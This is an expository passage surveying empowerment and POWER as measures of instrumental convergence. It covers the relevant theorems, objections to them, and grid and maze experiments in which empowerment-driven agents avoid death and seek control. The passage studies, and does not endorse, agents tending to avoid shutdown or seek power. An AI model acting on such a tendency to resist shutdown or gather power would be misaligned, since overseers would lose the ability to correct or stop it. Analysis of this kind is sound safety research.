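Empowerment needs a fixed horizon, and Turner and colleagues point out that its value can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, suppose an agent has to move at every step between a central cell and two side cells. Starting from the centre, it can be in either side cell after an odd number of steps but only in the centre after an even number. Its empowerment therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits, however long the horizon is. POWER, by contrast, settles at a single value, which is 7/12 for a very patient agent with uniformly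 distributed rewards.

The usual form of empowerment also counts only the places the agent could be at the horizon and ignores the paths to them. Suppose a lobby leads to two antechambers, each of which opens onto one final room. In a second version, both antechambers open onto both final rooms. In both versions, the agent could be in either of two places after one or more steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But if the antechambers carry rewards, only the second version always lets the agent combine the better antechamber with the better final room. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence over whole paths might fix this problem.

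Noise also affects the two measures differently. Suppose the floor of the third lobby is slippery, so the agent sometimes slides into one of the three rooms it wasn't aiming for, each equally likely. The second lobby stays reliable, with an empowerment of 1 bit and a POWER of 0.67.

| Chance of reaching the intended room from the third lobby | Empowerment there | POWER there | Goals for which the third door is best | Goals for which the second door is best |
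|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 bits | 0.80 | 57% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.96 bits | 0.72 | 42% | 39% |
| 70% | 0.64 bits | 0.68 | 35% | 43% |

At 80%, the empowerment agent switches to the second door, although the third is still best for more goals. At 70%, the second door is best for more goals, but the third lobby still has slightly more POWER. POWER is an average, so large gains for some goals can outweigh small losses for a larger number of others. Neither empowerment nor POWER perfectly predicts what a random-goal agent will do. The theorems don't help here either, because irregular noise can prevent one set of options from containing an exact copy of another.

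The last difference appears when goals are not evenly spread. If the reward of the single room behind the first door varies between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, half the time it is higher than any other reward could be. The first door is then best for 4/7 of goals, the third for 2/7 and the second for 1/7. The POWER of the first lobby rises to 1, the highest of the three. Its empowerment is still 0 bits, and the empowerment agent still takes the third door, because empowerment does not depend on goals.

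The relabelling theorem still holds after this change, but only because it also covers cases where some other room has the wider range of rewards. Four of the seven rooms that could have the wider range are behind the third door. That is no reason to expect the agent to take the third door if we know that the favoured room is behind the first.

### Effective empowerment and average reward

Another theorem connects empowerment with reward directly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) studies an assistant that tries to increase a person's control over what happens instead of guessing what the person wants. It measures this control as effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry about later states under the policies the person and assistant actually follow. The paper adds this up over time, discounting later steps.

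Their result is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is the person's effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person obtains across possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses actions with higher value. If β is 5 and E is 0.25 (in units based on natural logarithms), then J must be at least 0.27. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward.

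The theorem requires four assumptions:

- Goals are evenly spread, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable.
- The person can reach every state eventually.
- The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value.
- The horizon is long enough, with γ close to 1.

The proof first shows that, over a long horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about later states than about the person's goal. It then shows that actions can reveal much about a goal only if the person has enough reward at stake to favour some actions over others. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals would require a correction that gives more weight to the states people are likely to want.

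The theorem gives some support to the claim that control is useful for many goals. But for a given amount of effective empowerment, its guarantee weakens as β rises, and low effective empowerment doesn't imply low reward. The person in the theorem also pursues an ordinary goal rather than empowerment for its own sake.

More importantly for instrumental convergence, the proof assumes that where the person is now makes no difference in the long run. That assumption fails behind the three doors, because nobody can get back out, so the proof doesn't cover traps or permanent shutdown. Myers and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a family that has a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't stand in the way of having children for that reason.

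### Ranking options by power

The theorems of Turner and his co-authors concern agents that collect rewards step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney drops this assumption. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value the outcomes.

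He draws each agent's utilities at random, without favouring any outcome, and excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and he gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Relation | When position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
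|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority | A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, after relabelling B's outcomes | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | As interiority, after relabelling B's outcomes | Chooses A more often than B |

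The third door outranks the others only by permuted inclusion, because no room is behind two doors. Survival is a better example of plain inclusion. If an agent that stays alive could bring about whatever would follow its death by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. Money and energy may come close to interiority if they help with every goal, although Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised.

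Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and we often can't rank them by power. Suppose the agent in the third lobby has to use one of two levers instead of choosing a room freely. The first lets it rule out one room, then sends it to one of the other three at random. The second lets it pick a room to favour, then sends it there half the time and to each of the other three one time in six.

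An agent that is happy with any room except one should pull the first lever, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second does so with probability 5/6. An agent that wants one particular room should pull the second lever, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Whether random agents mostly pull the first or the second depends on whether they are mostly easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's assumptions do not specify. If rewards are independent and evenly spread, the levers have the same POWER, and each is best for half of all goals.

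Tarsney uses choices of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations can be a convergent instrumental goal. This applies to empowerment, which ranks all situations by giving each a number. The first lever has an empowerment of 0.42 bits and the second 0.21, so an empowerment agent always pulls the first, even though that is the wrong lever for agents that are hard to please. In cases like this, agents with other goals may have no common tendency that the empowerment agent could be exaggerating.

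The limit matters less if an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A door that led to all seven rooms would be at least as good as any other door for every goal. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. But Tarsney thinks the convergence results may be relatively uninformative about what agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might want.

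### Objections to the theorems

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, of course more of it is useful. Tarsney accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary but thinks they still matter. The results imply that agents may accept a cost or a risk to get more power, and they cover survival and information as special cases. The detour example is a further reply on behalf of POWER, since a result that fails in some environments can't be true by definition.

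Gallow also argues that few goals are convergent if we assume little about the designers of AI systems. Thorstad reports that Gallow lists only preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Taking power from people is not on the list, and it might even remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney agrees that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings. He finds it plausible that agents with conflicting goals who won't defer to each other must compete for power, but leaves a proof to future work. None of the theorems here shows that agents would take power from people.

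A different objection is that relabelling reveals little about any particular agent. Suppose a designer deliberately gives the highest reward to the room behind the first door. Most relabellings of the agent's rewards would send it elsewhere, but it acts on the rewards it has. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad considers the reply that such an agent could easily have ended up with one of the other reward functions. He answers with an analogy: he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these options would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

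Turner and colleagues already grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some relabellings are more likely than others in practice, but they say it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. If random goals only represent ignorance of the agent's goal, as they do for Tarsney, the 4/7 in the example is a reasonable starting estimate, and evidence about the agent's training should change it. Thorstad's point is then that we know a good deal about how people train AI systems.

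Thorstad's other objection is to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If sophisticated agents would instead treat Dreamland's states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict whether they will avoid shutdown.

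The same thing happens in the three-door example if someone splits the single room behind the first door into ten harmless copies with independent rewards. There are now 16 rooms, and the first door is best for 10/16 of goals. Its lobby has a POWER of 10/11 and an empowerment of 3.32 bits, both the highest of the three. The empowerment agent also switches to the first door, even though the added rooms are only copies of a harmless one.

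If an agent doesn't care which copy it gets, POWER can reflect this by always giving all ten copies the same reward. The lobby's POWER then goes back to 1/2, and the door is again best for 1/7 of goals. Empowerment stays at 3.32 bits as long as the agent's sensors can distinguish the copies. But anyone who merges the ten copies has to explain why the four rooms behind the third door still count as four. If those rooms were also interchangeable, the second door would be best for half of all goals.

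One possible reason to treat Dreamland as a single state is that many goals concern the world outside the agent, such as winning a chess game or reaching a lamp. For these goals, it doesn't matter which sheep an agent in Dreamland is counting, but it may matter a great deal what an active agent does. This reason is sensible, but it assumes something about what goals are like, and the theorems were supposed to work without such an assumption.

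Tarsney's inclusion result avoids the problem in some cases because it doesn't count states. If an active agent could enter Dreamland whenever it liked, staying active would offer everything Dreamland does and more, however many copies the designers added. The result doesn't cover the three doors, because an agent that has gone through the third door can never reach the rooms behind the first.

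## Measuring empowerment across the positions of a grid or maze

In the first well-known results on empowerment, from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues calculated how much empowerment an agent would have in each cell of two simple grid worlds and drew the values as shaded maps. No agent acted on these values, so the maps describe environments rather than agents' behaviour. This makes them relevant to link (a), the claim that some states help with many different goals, but they can support it only if there is an independent way to tell which cells are helpful.

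### A box on an open grid

One of the two worlds is an infinite grid of square cells. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is

E = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

The agent can therefore reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits in every cell. Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box in one cell and repeated the five-step calculation.

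| Box | Does the agent sense the box? | Empowerment across the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Fixed | Makes no difference | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest beside the box |
| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, highest at the box |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box is an obstacle. An agent right beside it can reach 58 cells instead of 61, because it loses the cell under the box and the two farthest cells in the line behind it, which the detour puts out of range. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 58, or about 5.86 bits.

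A pushable box doesn't block the agent, so it can still reach all 61 cells. By taking different routes to the same cell, it can also leave the box in different places. Where empowerment is highest, the agent can reach about 220 combinations of agent and box positions, which gives it as much empowerment as an agent on an empty grid has with ten steps instead of five.

That highest point is on top of the box. *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) notes that the agent can start there but can never return, because stepping towards the box pushes it away. An agent that starts anywhere else therefore can't reach it either.

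If the agent can't sense the pushable box, it still pushes it as before, but its sensor readings are the same as on an empty grid. Empowerment is therefore the same at every position again, although the world and the agent's strength haven't changed.

A position beside a pushable box helps with some goals, such as getting the box into a particular place, but not with goals that concern only where the agent stands. The 2005 paper has no separate measure of usefulness for the box world, and concludes only that empowerment seems to discover "intuitively interesting places". It does have a separate measure of usefulness for its other world, a maze.

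### The ten-by-ten maze

The maze has 100 cells, with walls between some of them. The agent has the same five actions and again senses only its own position. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment across the maze for four horizons.

| Horizon | Lowest empowerment | Highest empowerment | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
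| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

When empowerment is measured over one step, only the walls right next to the agent affect it. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent in a locked room could then have as much empowerment as one in an open field. Empowerment measured over more steps reflects more of the maze's layout.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the average length of the shortest paths from each cell to all the others. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance, but the relation has a good deal of scatter and comes from a single maze.

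Average distance is a reasonable measure of usefulness because it equals the expected number of steps to a goal placed at random in one of the other cells.

### Why the result is not circular

Ten-step empowerment depends on how many cells lie within ten steps. The formula does not include average distance, so the distance to cells farther away has no effect. A five-cell corridor with a two-step horizon illustrates the difference between empowerment and average distance.

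| Cell | Cells within two steps | Empowerment | Average distance to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either end | 3 | 1.58 bits | 2.5 steps |
| Next to an end | 4 | 2.00 bits | 1.75 steps |
| Middle | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1.5 steps |

Suppose a lamp is placed at random in one of the five cells. Starting in the middle is better than starting at the left end for three of the five lamp positions. The two starts are equally good if the lamp is in the cell between them, and the middle is worse only if the lamp is at the left end.

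The two quantities are not completely independent, however. Let N(k) be the number of cells within k steps of the agent, including its own, and let g be the number of cells in the whole maze. Empowerment with a horizon of k is log₂ N(k). The total distance to all other cells is

total distance = (g − N(0)) + (g − N(1)) + (g − N(2)) + …

because a cell three steps away, for example, is out of reach at horizons of zero, one and two, and so adds three to the total. For the end of the corridor this gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, or 2.5 for each of the other four cells. For the middle it gives 4 + 2 = 6, or 1.5 each.

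Average distance therefore depends on the counts at every horizon, whereas an empowerment map uses the count at only one. Klyubin and colleagues found that the count at ten steps was a fair guide to the others in their maze, but this was not guaranteed.

With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on how many neighbours a cell has. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that points with equally few neighbours can differ greatly in their average distance from the rest of the network, since one may be attached to a busy hub and another to a remote branch. *A Faster Method to Estimate Closeness Centrality Ranking* (2017) reports no general correlation between a point's number of neighbours and its closeness to other points, although the point with the most neighbours always ranked at or near the top for closeness.

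Longer horizons can also be misleading. Suppose a three-cell corridor joins two 3×3 rooms, meeting each at the middle of one side. The average distance to the other cells is 3.4 steps from the middle of the corridor and 4.05 steps from the centre of a room.

| Horizon | Empowerment at the centre of a room | Empowerment in the middle of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
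| 3 steps | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 4 steps | 3.58 bits | 4.09 bits |

When empowerment is calculated over two steps, it is higher in the room than in the corridor, although the room is the worse start for a random goal. It doesn't become higher in the corridor until four steps.

### What the maze says about goals and agents

The maze result gives (a) only modest support. It covers one kind of goal, reaching a cell. The agent can also get from any cell to any other, unlike an agent that has gone through one of the three doors. A bad start therefore only delays it, and where it starts would matter little to a sufficiently patient agent.

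The result doesn't test link (b), the claim that agents with ordinary goals go to such states. An agent that doesn't yet know where the lamp will be has good reason to wait in the middle of the corridor. But an agent at the left end that wants a lamp in the next cell takes one step and stops, without visiting the middle. If the lamp is at the far end, the agent passes through the middle only because it is on the way.

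### Closeness centrality

Closeness centrality is the network-science term for the inverse of average distance. Anthony and colleagues compared it with empowerment in worlds much larger than the maze, starting with the pushable box. They treated each combination of agent and box positions as a point in a network and linked two points wherever a single action leads from one to the other. This gives the box world the independent measure that the 2005 paper lacked.

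Anthony and colleagues calculated empowerment for horizons of three, five and seven steps, and found that it correlated strongly with closeness wherever the box was within the agent's reach. At positions farther from the box, empowerment was constant while closeness kept falling.

The comparison has a weakness, though. Average distance isn't finite on an infinite grid, so Anthony and colleagues kept only the 419,121 states within 30 steps of a start on top of the box. This cutoff itself makes states near the box central. The middle cells of a round patch of empty grid also have the shortest average distance to the rest, even though empowerment is the same everywhere on an empty grid. Anthony and colleagues found nearly proportional results with cutoffs of 20 and 25 steps, but these smaller patches are also centred on the box, so the check doesn't remove the problem.

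Their other test avoids this problem. They generated a scale-free network of 400,000 points, in which a few points have many links and most have few, and calculated empowerment for two to seven steps. Even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness among the most central points. Anthony and colleagues expected a simple local version of centrality to do about as well, and described the comparison as a "sanity check" on empowerment.

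Salge and colleagues pointed out that the relation can't hold in general, because a world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon. They suggested that it may hold only where the world is fairly uniform, so that the agent's surroundings resemble the rest of it. As of 2013, nobody had worked out even a partial list of the worlds where the relation holds.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) provides the first formal link between empowerment and centrality, for a version of empowerment in which the agent can adjust its plan along the way. From its current position, the agent can bring about a range of probability distributions over future states. The central distribution is the one that minimizes the distance to the farthest of these, and empowerment equals that minimum distance. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure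 of how much two distributions differ. If the agent can choose freely among four outcomes, the central distribution gives each a probability of one quarter, and every outcome lies 2 bits away from it, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits.

This is a different kind of centrality from average distance, so the theorem doesn't explain the scatter in the 2005 maze. Their second result, which equates empowerment with the time an agent saves by choosing its course deliberately, comes closer to explaining it. If an agent at a crossing picks one of four passages at random, and returns to the crossing after each wrong pick, it needs four attempts on average to enter the passage it wants. If it chooses deliberately, it needs one. The logarithm of this fourfold saving is again 2 bits.

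Ji and colleagues also address how useful such positions are. In a world with a finite number of states, they prove that

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the agent's choice among its learned courses of action carries about later states. J is the average reward from picking the best of those courses once the agent learns its reward function. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest case, variance equal to the number of states. The guaranteed reward is therefore about half of I.

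This supports (a) more generally than any map can, since it doesn't depend on a particular maze. But it only guarantees a minimum and doesn't rank positions. As with the slippery lobby behind the third door, a position with less empowerment can still be better for a random goal.

### Newer maps

Several recent studies include similar maps. Ji and colleagues mapped empowerment in an eight-by-eight grid with walls and narrow openings. When they weighted the near future heavily, looking about two steps ahead on average, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of the area on each side. When they looked about 20 steps ahead, it was highest in the doorway. In another grid, where a key gives access to extra cells, empowerment was highest when the agent was at the centre of the room and held the key.

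In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, using simulated robots that move continuously instead of on a grid. In a maze, the estimate peaked at the two junctions and fell in corners and dead ends. In an arena with a ball, it peaked around the ball, dropped when the robot kicked the ball out of reach, and rose again as the robot caught up with it. The estimate was also very low at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit.

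These results match both maps from 2005, but they are not strong evidence that the pattern is real, because Garg and colleagues judged their method by how well it reproduced that pattern. They could not feasibly calculate the true values, so they checked whether their estimates were high where one would expect. Four other methods that they adapted for comparison did not produce comparable maps.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether high-empowerment positions are useful for other goals. Schneider and Krug's team trained agents in a grid to seek high empowerment, then retrained them to reach a goal cell, and repeated this for every possible goal cell. With a simple learning algorithm, these agents learned to reach their goals with less experience than agents trained from scratch.

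Part of the benefit may have come from practice in moving around. Agents whose initial training didn't direct them to high-empowerment cells also beat those trained from scratch, though by a smaller margin. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, the initial training produced no clear improvement.

### Horizons, uneven goals and sensors

Maps are uninformative if the horizon is too short or too long. In the five-cell corridor, an agent with four steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so every cell has an empowerment of 2.32 bits, even though the middle is still the best start. In the 2005 maze, a horizon of 100 steps would give every cell 6.64 bits. Schneider and colleagues found a mostly uniform map at 32 steps, and their agents benefited less from the first training when the horizon was very short or very long. Salge and colleagues call the problem with long horizons the "Tragedy of the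 Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

Researchers therefore have to choose the horizon. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest one and lengthening it until differences appear. Schneider and colleagues instead add up empowerment over many horizons, giving less weight to the longer ones. Either rule is better than trying several horizons and keeping the one that best matches average distance, because that would build the expected answer into the measure.

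The link between empowerment and usefulness also depends on where the goals are. If the lamp in the corridor hangs at one end or the other with equal probability, it is on average two steps from every cell, so the middle has no advantage. If it hangs at the left end three-quarters of the time, the left end is the best start, with an average distance of one step, even though its empowerment is the lowest. Ji and colleagues prove that in an extreme case of uneven goals, a position can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be of no help.

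The designer's choice of sensors matters just as much. When the agent's sensors don't register the box, empowerment is the same at every position, even though someone who wants the box moved is still better off beside it.

Extra sensing can also cause problems. If an agent remembered every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would count as a separate outcome, and empowerment would again be the same at every position. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, warn that an agent may gain empowerment by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". In one experiment, set in a survival game, they counted only the agent's inventory. Otherwise, the agent's ability to lower its own health at will would have added to its empowerment.

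In continuous worlds, sensor resolution alone can determine the measured empowerment. A robot arm that can put a cup in any of 1,000 distinguishable spots within one millimetre has almost 10 bits of empowerment, although hardly anyone would care which spot it chose. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit in this way while its effect on any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero.

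## Experiments with agents rewarded for control

Later experiments went beyond the 2005 maps of the box world and the maze by letting an agent act on its empowerment. The agent usually follows a greedy rule, looking one action ahead and taking the action that leads to the most empowerment. Its behaviour depends on its objective, which is always some version of empowerment, and on its model of the world, which includes its body, its sensors and what happens when it dies. Either can produce behaviour that looks like evidence for instrumental convergence.

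### Balancing a pole

Engineers often test control programs on a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The program pushes the cart left or right along a track, and its designer normally rewards it for keeping the pole upright. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) replaced that reward with empowerment.

The agent could push a one-kilogram cart with a force of 10 newtons in either direction. It looked ten steps ahead, which gives 2¹⁰ or 1,024 sequences of pushes. Only the pole's final angle counted as an outcome, and angles were sorted into 101 bins, so empowerment could never exceed log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The objective didn't favour any angle over another. The agent's model of the world contained the equations of motion and a rule that a pole stops when it has fallen onto the cart.

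The agent balanced the pole. For a pole starting at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical and drops abruptly to zero beyond a critical angle. Past that angle, the agent's push is too weak to make a difference, and the pole falls.

However, the upright pole is not the state with the most empowerment. A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical has up to 0.07 bits more, because the agent can move it to slightly more angles from there. An experimenter could start the system in such a state, but the agent cannot reach it by itself, so choosing the highest value on a map of empowerment would wrongly predict a leaning pole. The extra 0.07 bits also disappear in a version without a cart, where a motor turns the pole at its base.

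Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. After the pole has fallen, the agent can still push the cart along the track, but its empowerment is zero because the cart's position doesn't count as an outcome. An agent that also sensed the position would keep some empowerment. One that sensed only the position would probably have little reason to hold up the pole, because the pole weighs a tenth as much as the cart.

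Klyubin and colleagues also discuss the goal of making the pole fall to the right, for which balancing is pointless. An agent that starts with the pole upright can easily achieve this, but an agent whose pole has fallen to the right can't get it upright again. They conclude that a state with high empowerment is a good one for an agent to be in before it has been given a goal. This supports link (a), the claim that some states help with many different goals, as the crossing in the maze does. It also has the same limit, because an agent that has been given this goal should let the pole fall, while the empowerment agent will keep balancing it.

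They suggest that a longer horizon can close this gap for living things. Chasing prey uses up a predator's energy and time, which lowers its short-term empowerment, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and so gives it more options later. That reply works for food, but not for goals that leave the agent no better equipped afterwards, such as getting a pole to lie on its right side.

### Sensors, bodies and building

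In another experiment in the 2008 paper, an evolutionary algorithm used empowerment to design an agent's sensor. The agent lived on an endless grid with a source whose signal faded with distance, and it could step in four directions or stay put. The sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions within a 21-by-21 square around the agent, and its only output was which detector received the strongest signal. The algorithm added and removed detectors at random and kept the sensors that gave the agent the highest four-step empowerment, after subtracting a tiny penalty for each detector.

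For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were clusters of detectors, which showed the agent's rough position relative to the source. From 12 cells onwards, the best sensors were arcs, which showed only the direction of the source. Arcs had already appeared in the populations at shorter distances but had scored lower. Klyubin and colleagues stress that the switch was "emphatically not designed into the model".

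The distance at which it happened probably does reflect the design. A detector could be at most ten cells from the agent along either axis, and the agent could move only four cells, so few detectors could cover the source from much farther away. In the first version of the experiment, from 2005, the best sensor provided 4.32 bits at the source. This is log₂ 20, so the agent could make any of its 20 detectors the strongest one. At a point 20 cells east and 20 cells north of the source, the figure was only 2.81 bits, or about seven distinguishable outcomes.

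The same researchers also fixed the sensor and let the agent's moves evolve. The evolved sets of moves varied much more than the evolved sensors, because many different sets gave exactly the same empowerment. Close to the source, four moves were enough to produce all 16 readings of the fixed sensor.

A control objective can also favour abilities that have no other use. In the 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in complete darkness. If eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment will remove them. But if the agent can produce a flash that its eyes can see, selection will preserve both the eyes and the flash. This is a counterexample to any simple version of (a), because the control the flash gives the agent may not help with any other goal.

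Memory can add to control too. In the 2008 paper, a Sony AIBO robot dog tilted its head at random every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. A book blocked its view for 100 out of every 200 or so actions.

The researchers then searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's empowerment. The search program had no direct information about the book, but where the book made a real difference to what the head movements could achieve, the best memories recorded whether it was there. In those cases, the robot had more control over its surroundings when it knew more about them.

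In all these cases, a program outside the agent selected the sensors, moves or memory. The experiments show which features a control objective favours in an agent's design. These features are loosely related to the cognitive enhancement and better technology on Bostrom's list, but the agent did not seek them.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up or place one block at a time, destroy the block it carried or do nothing. Its objective was to maximize the number of different locations where it could be after 15 steps. The positions of the blocks didn't count, so building helped only if it gave the agent more locations to reach.

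With 12 actions there are about 15 quadrillion 15-step sequences, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones in an exact model of the world and counted the locations they led to. This can miss outcomes that are hard to reach. If one random sequence in a thousand ends at a location, that location has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. The agent therefore tends to respond more to nearby threats and to places it can reach by several routes.

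Salge and colleagues compared agents with three kinds of body in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. An agent that could fly dug a shaft and destroyed the blocks. An agent that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't climb out of a hole. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

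This complicates the claim in link (c) that an agent seeking control will gather resources. Earth was a building material for the climber but only an obstacle for the flyer. An agent that seeks control may collect something, destroy it or leave it alone, depending on its body.

The agent that stayed put also shows that potential control can differ greatly from what an agent does. Its empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging, even though it would have been trapped there. A variant called sustainable empowerment counts only states from which the agent can return.

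*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from images, with a horizon of five steps. In worlds small enough for exact calculation, the estimates closely matched the true values. Empowerment was high near boxes that the agent could push and low near a fixed box. The 2005 map showed the same pattern, but here nobody had to decide that the box's position should count, because the box was visible in the image. In a world with two rooms and a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent had it, and then near the door. This comes closer to gathering resources, although the key is useful to this agent only because it opens the door.

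### How much of survival is built in

Salge and colleagues added lava to their world of blocks. An agent that stands next to lava dies. In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and walked across. It looked only one action ahead when choosing what to do, but each step towards building this bridge raised its estimated empowerment.

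In another world, lava spread from one corner every five turns. Some agents put down a block and stood on it as an island, some sealed themselves underground and dug tunnels, and some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. They all started from the same position, and their strategies diverged only because of the random sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials. (This is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6%.)

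Mohamed and Rezende's agents also protected themselves. One built a wall to keep lava out of a corridor, and another learned to escape a predator in a simulation with continuous movement.

Salge and colleagues emphasise that the objective in these experiments contained no penalty for dying, and say that their agent avoids death because death would reduce its influence on the world. But they specified in their model of the world that a dead agent's commands no longer move it, so all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero.

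Klyubin and colleagues suggested the convention that a dead agent has zero empowerment in a 2005 footnote about predators. Empowerment can't be negative, so an agent that always chooses the highest value will refuse a fatal step whenever another step leaves it with at least two outcomes to choose between. This follows arithmetically from the convention, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

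A different assumption about death can reverse the behaviour. Suppose the ten-cell maze has a pit beside the closed end of the corridor, and an agent standing there looks two steps ahead.

| What happens after the agent jumps into the pit | Empowerment afterwards | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None of its actions has any effect | 0 bits | Walks towards the crossing |
| It restarts in a random cell | 2.2 bits on average | Jumps |
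| It restarts at the crossing | 3.17 bits | Jumps |
| It becomes a ghost that can walk through walls | 3.70 bits | Jumps |

The objective is the same in every row. Restarts are also common in practice, because many video games and training environments return an agent to the start when it dies, and operators can restart a program from a saved copy.

Mohamed and Rezende also used restarts. Lava reset their agent, and an agent caught by the predator reappeared in a random place. Their agents still avoided both, probably because a reset makes the outcome unpredictable. When the predator is about to catch the agent, the agent's actions have less effect on where it ends up, so its empowerment is low. But the agent is avoiding a loss of control that lasts only a few steps, and it would also avoid something harmless that kept moving it to random places.

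Even if death is defined as zero empowerment, the agent has no aversion to danger as such. It won't jump into the pit, but if it can sense that it is in the pit, the pit counts as one more place where it could end up. For an agent at the closed end, the number of places it can reach in two steps then rises from three to four, which raises its empowerment from 1.58 to 2.00 bits.

The convention that a dead agent can't act is reasonable because it is true of most bodies. It is also part of the model of the world, not the reward, so it doesn't make survival a final goal. Any agent that protects itself as a means to something else has to know what it would lose by dying. Omohundro's chess robot similarly has to know that it can't make moves while it is switched off.

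However, the convention determines only the last step. A greedy agent could have wandered into a corner where every move was fatal, or done nothing until the lava surrounded it. Instead, the agents built bridges, islands and dams in time, which supports (c). Salge and colleagues concede that an ordinary learning agent with a large penalty for touching lava would avoid it too, but they point out that such an agent would have no reason to dig tunnels for mobility unless someone also rewarded it for that.

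### Which behaviours are close to the definition

Some behaviours in these experiments require adding more to the empowerment formula than others do. The table starts with the behaviour closest to the definition of empowerment.

| Behaviour | What it requires besides the formula |
|---|---|
| Leaving dead ends | A long enough horizon |
| Refusing a fatal step | The assumption that a dead agent's actions all have the same effect |
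| Approaching movable objects | A sensor that registers the objects |
| Building stairs, bridges and dams | A suitable body, and the physics of blocks and lava |
| Balancing a pole | The equations of motion, a strong enough push and a sensor for the angle |

A dead end is a place from which an agent can reach few other places, so saying that an empowerment agent leaves dead ends nearly repeats the definition of empowerment.

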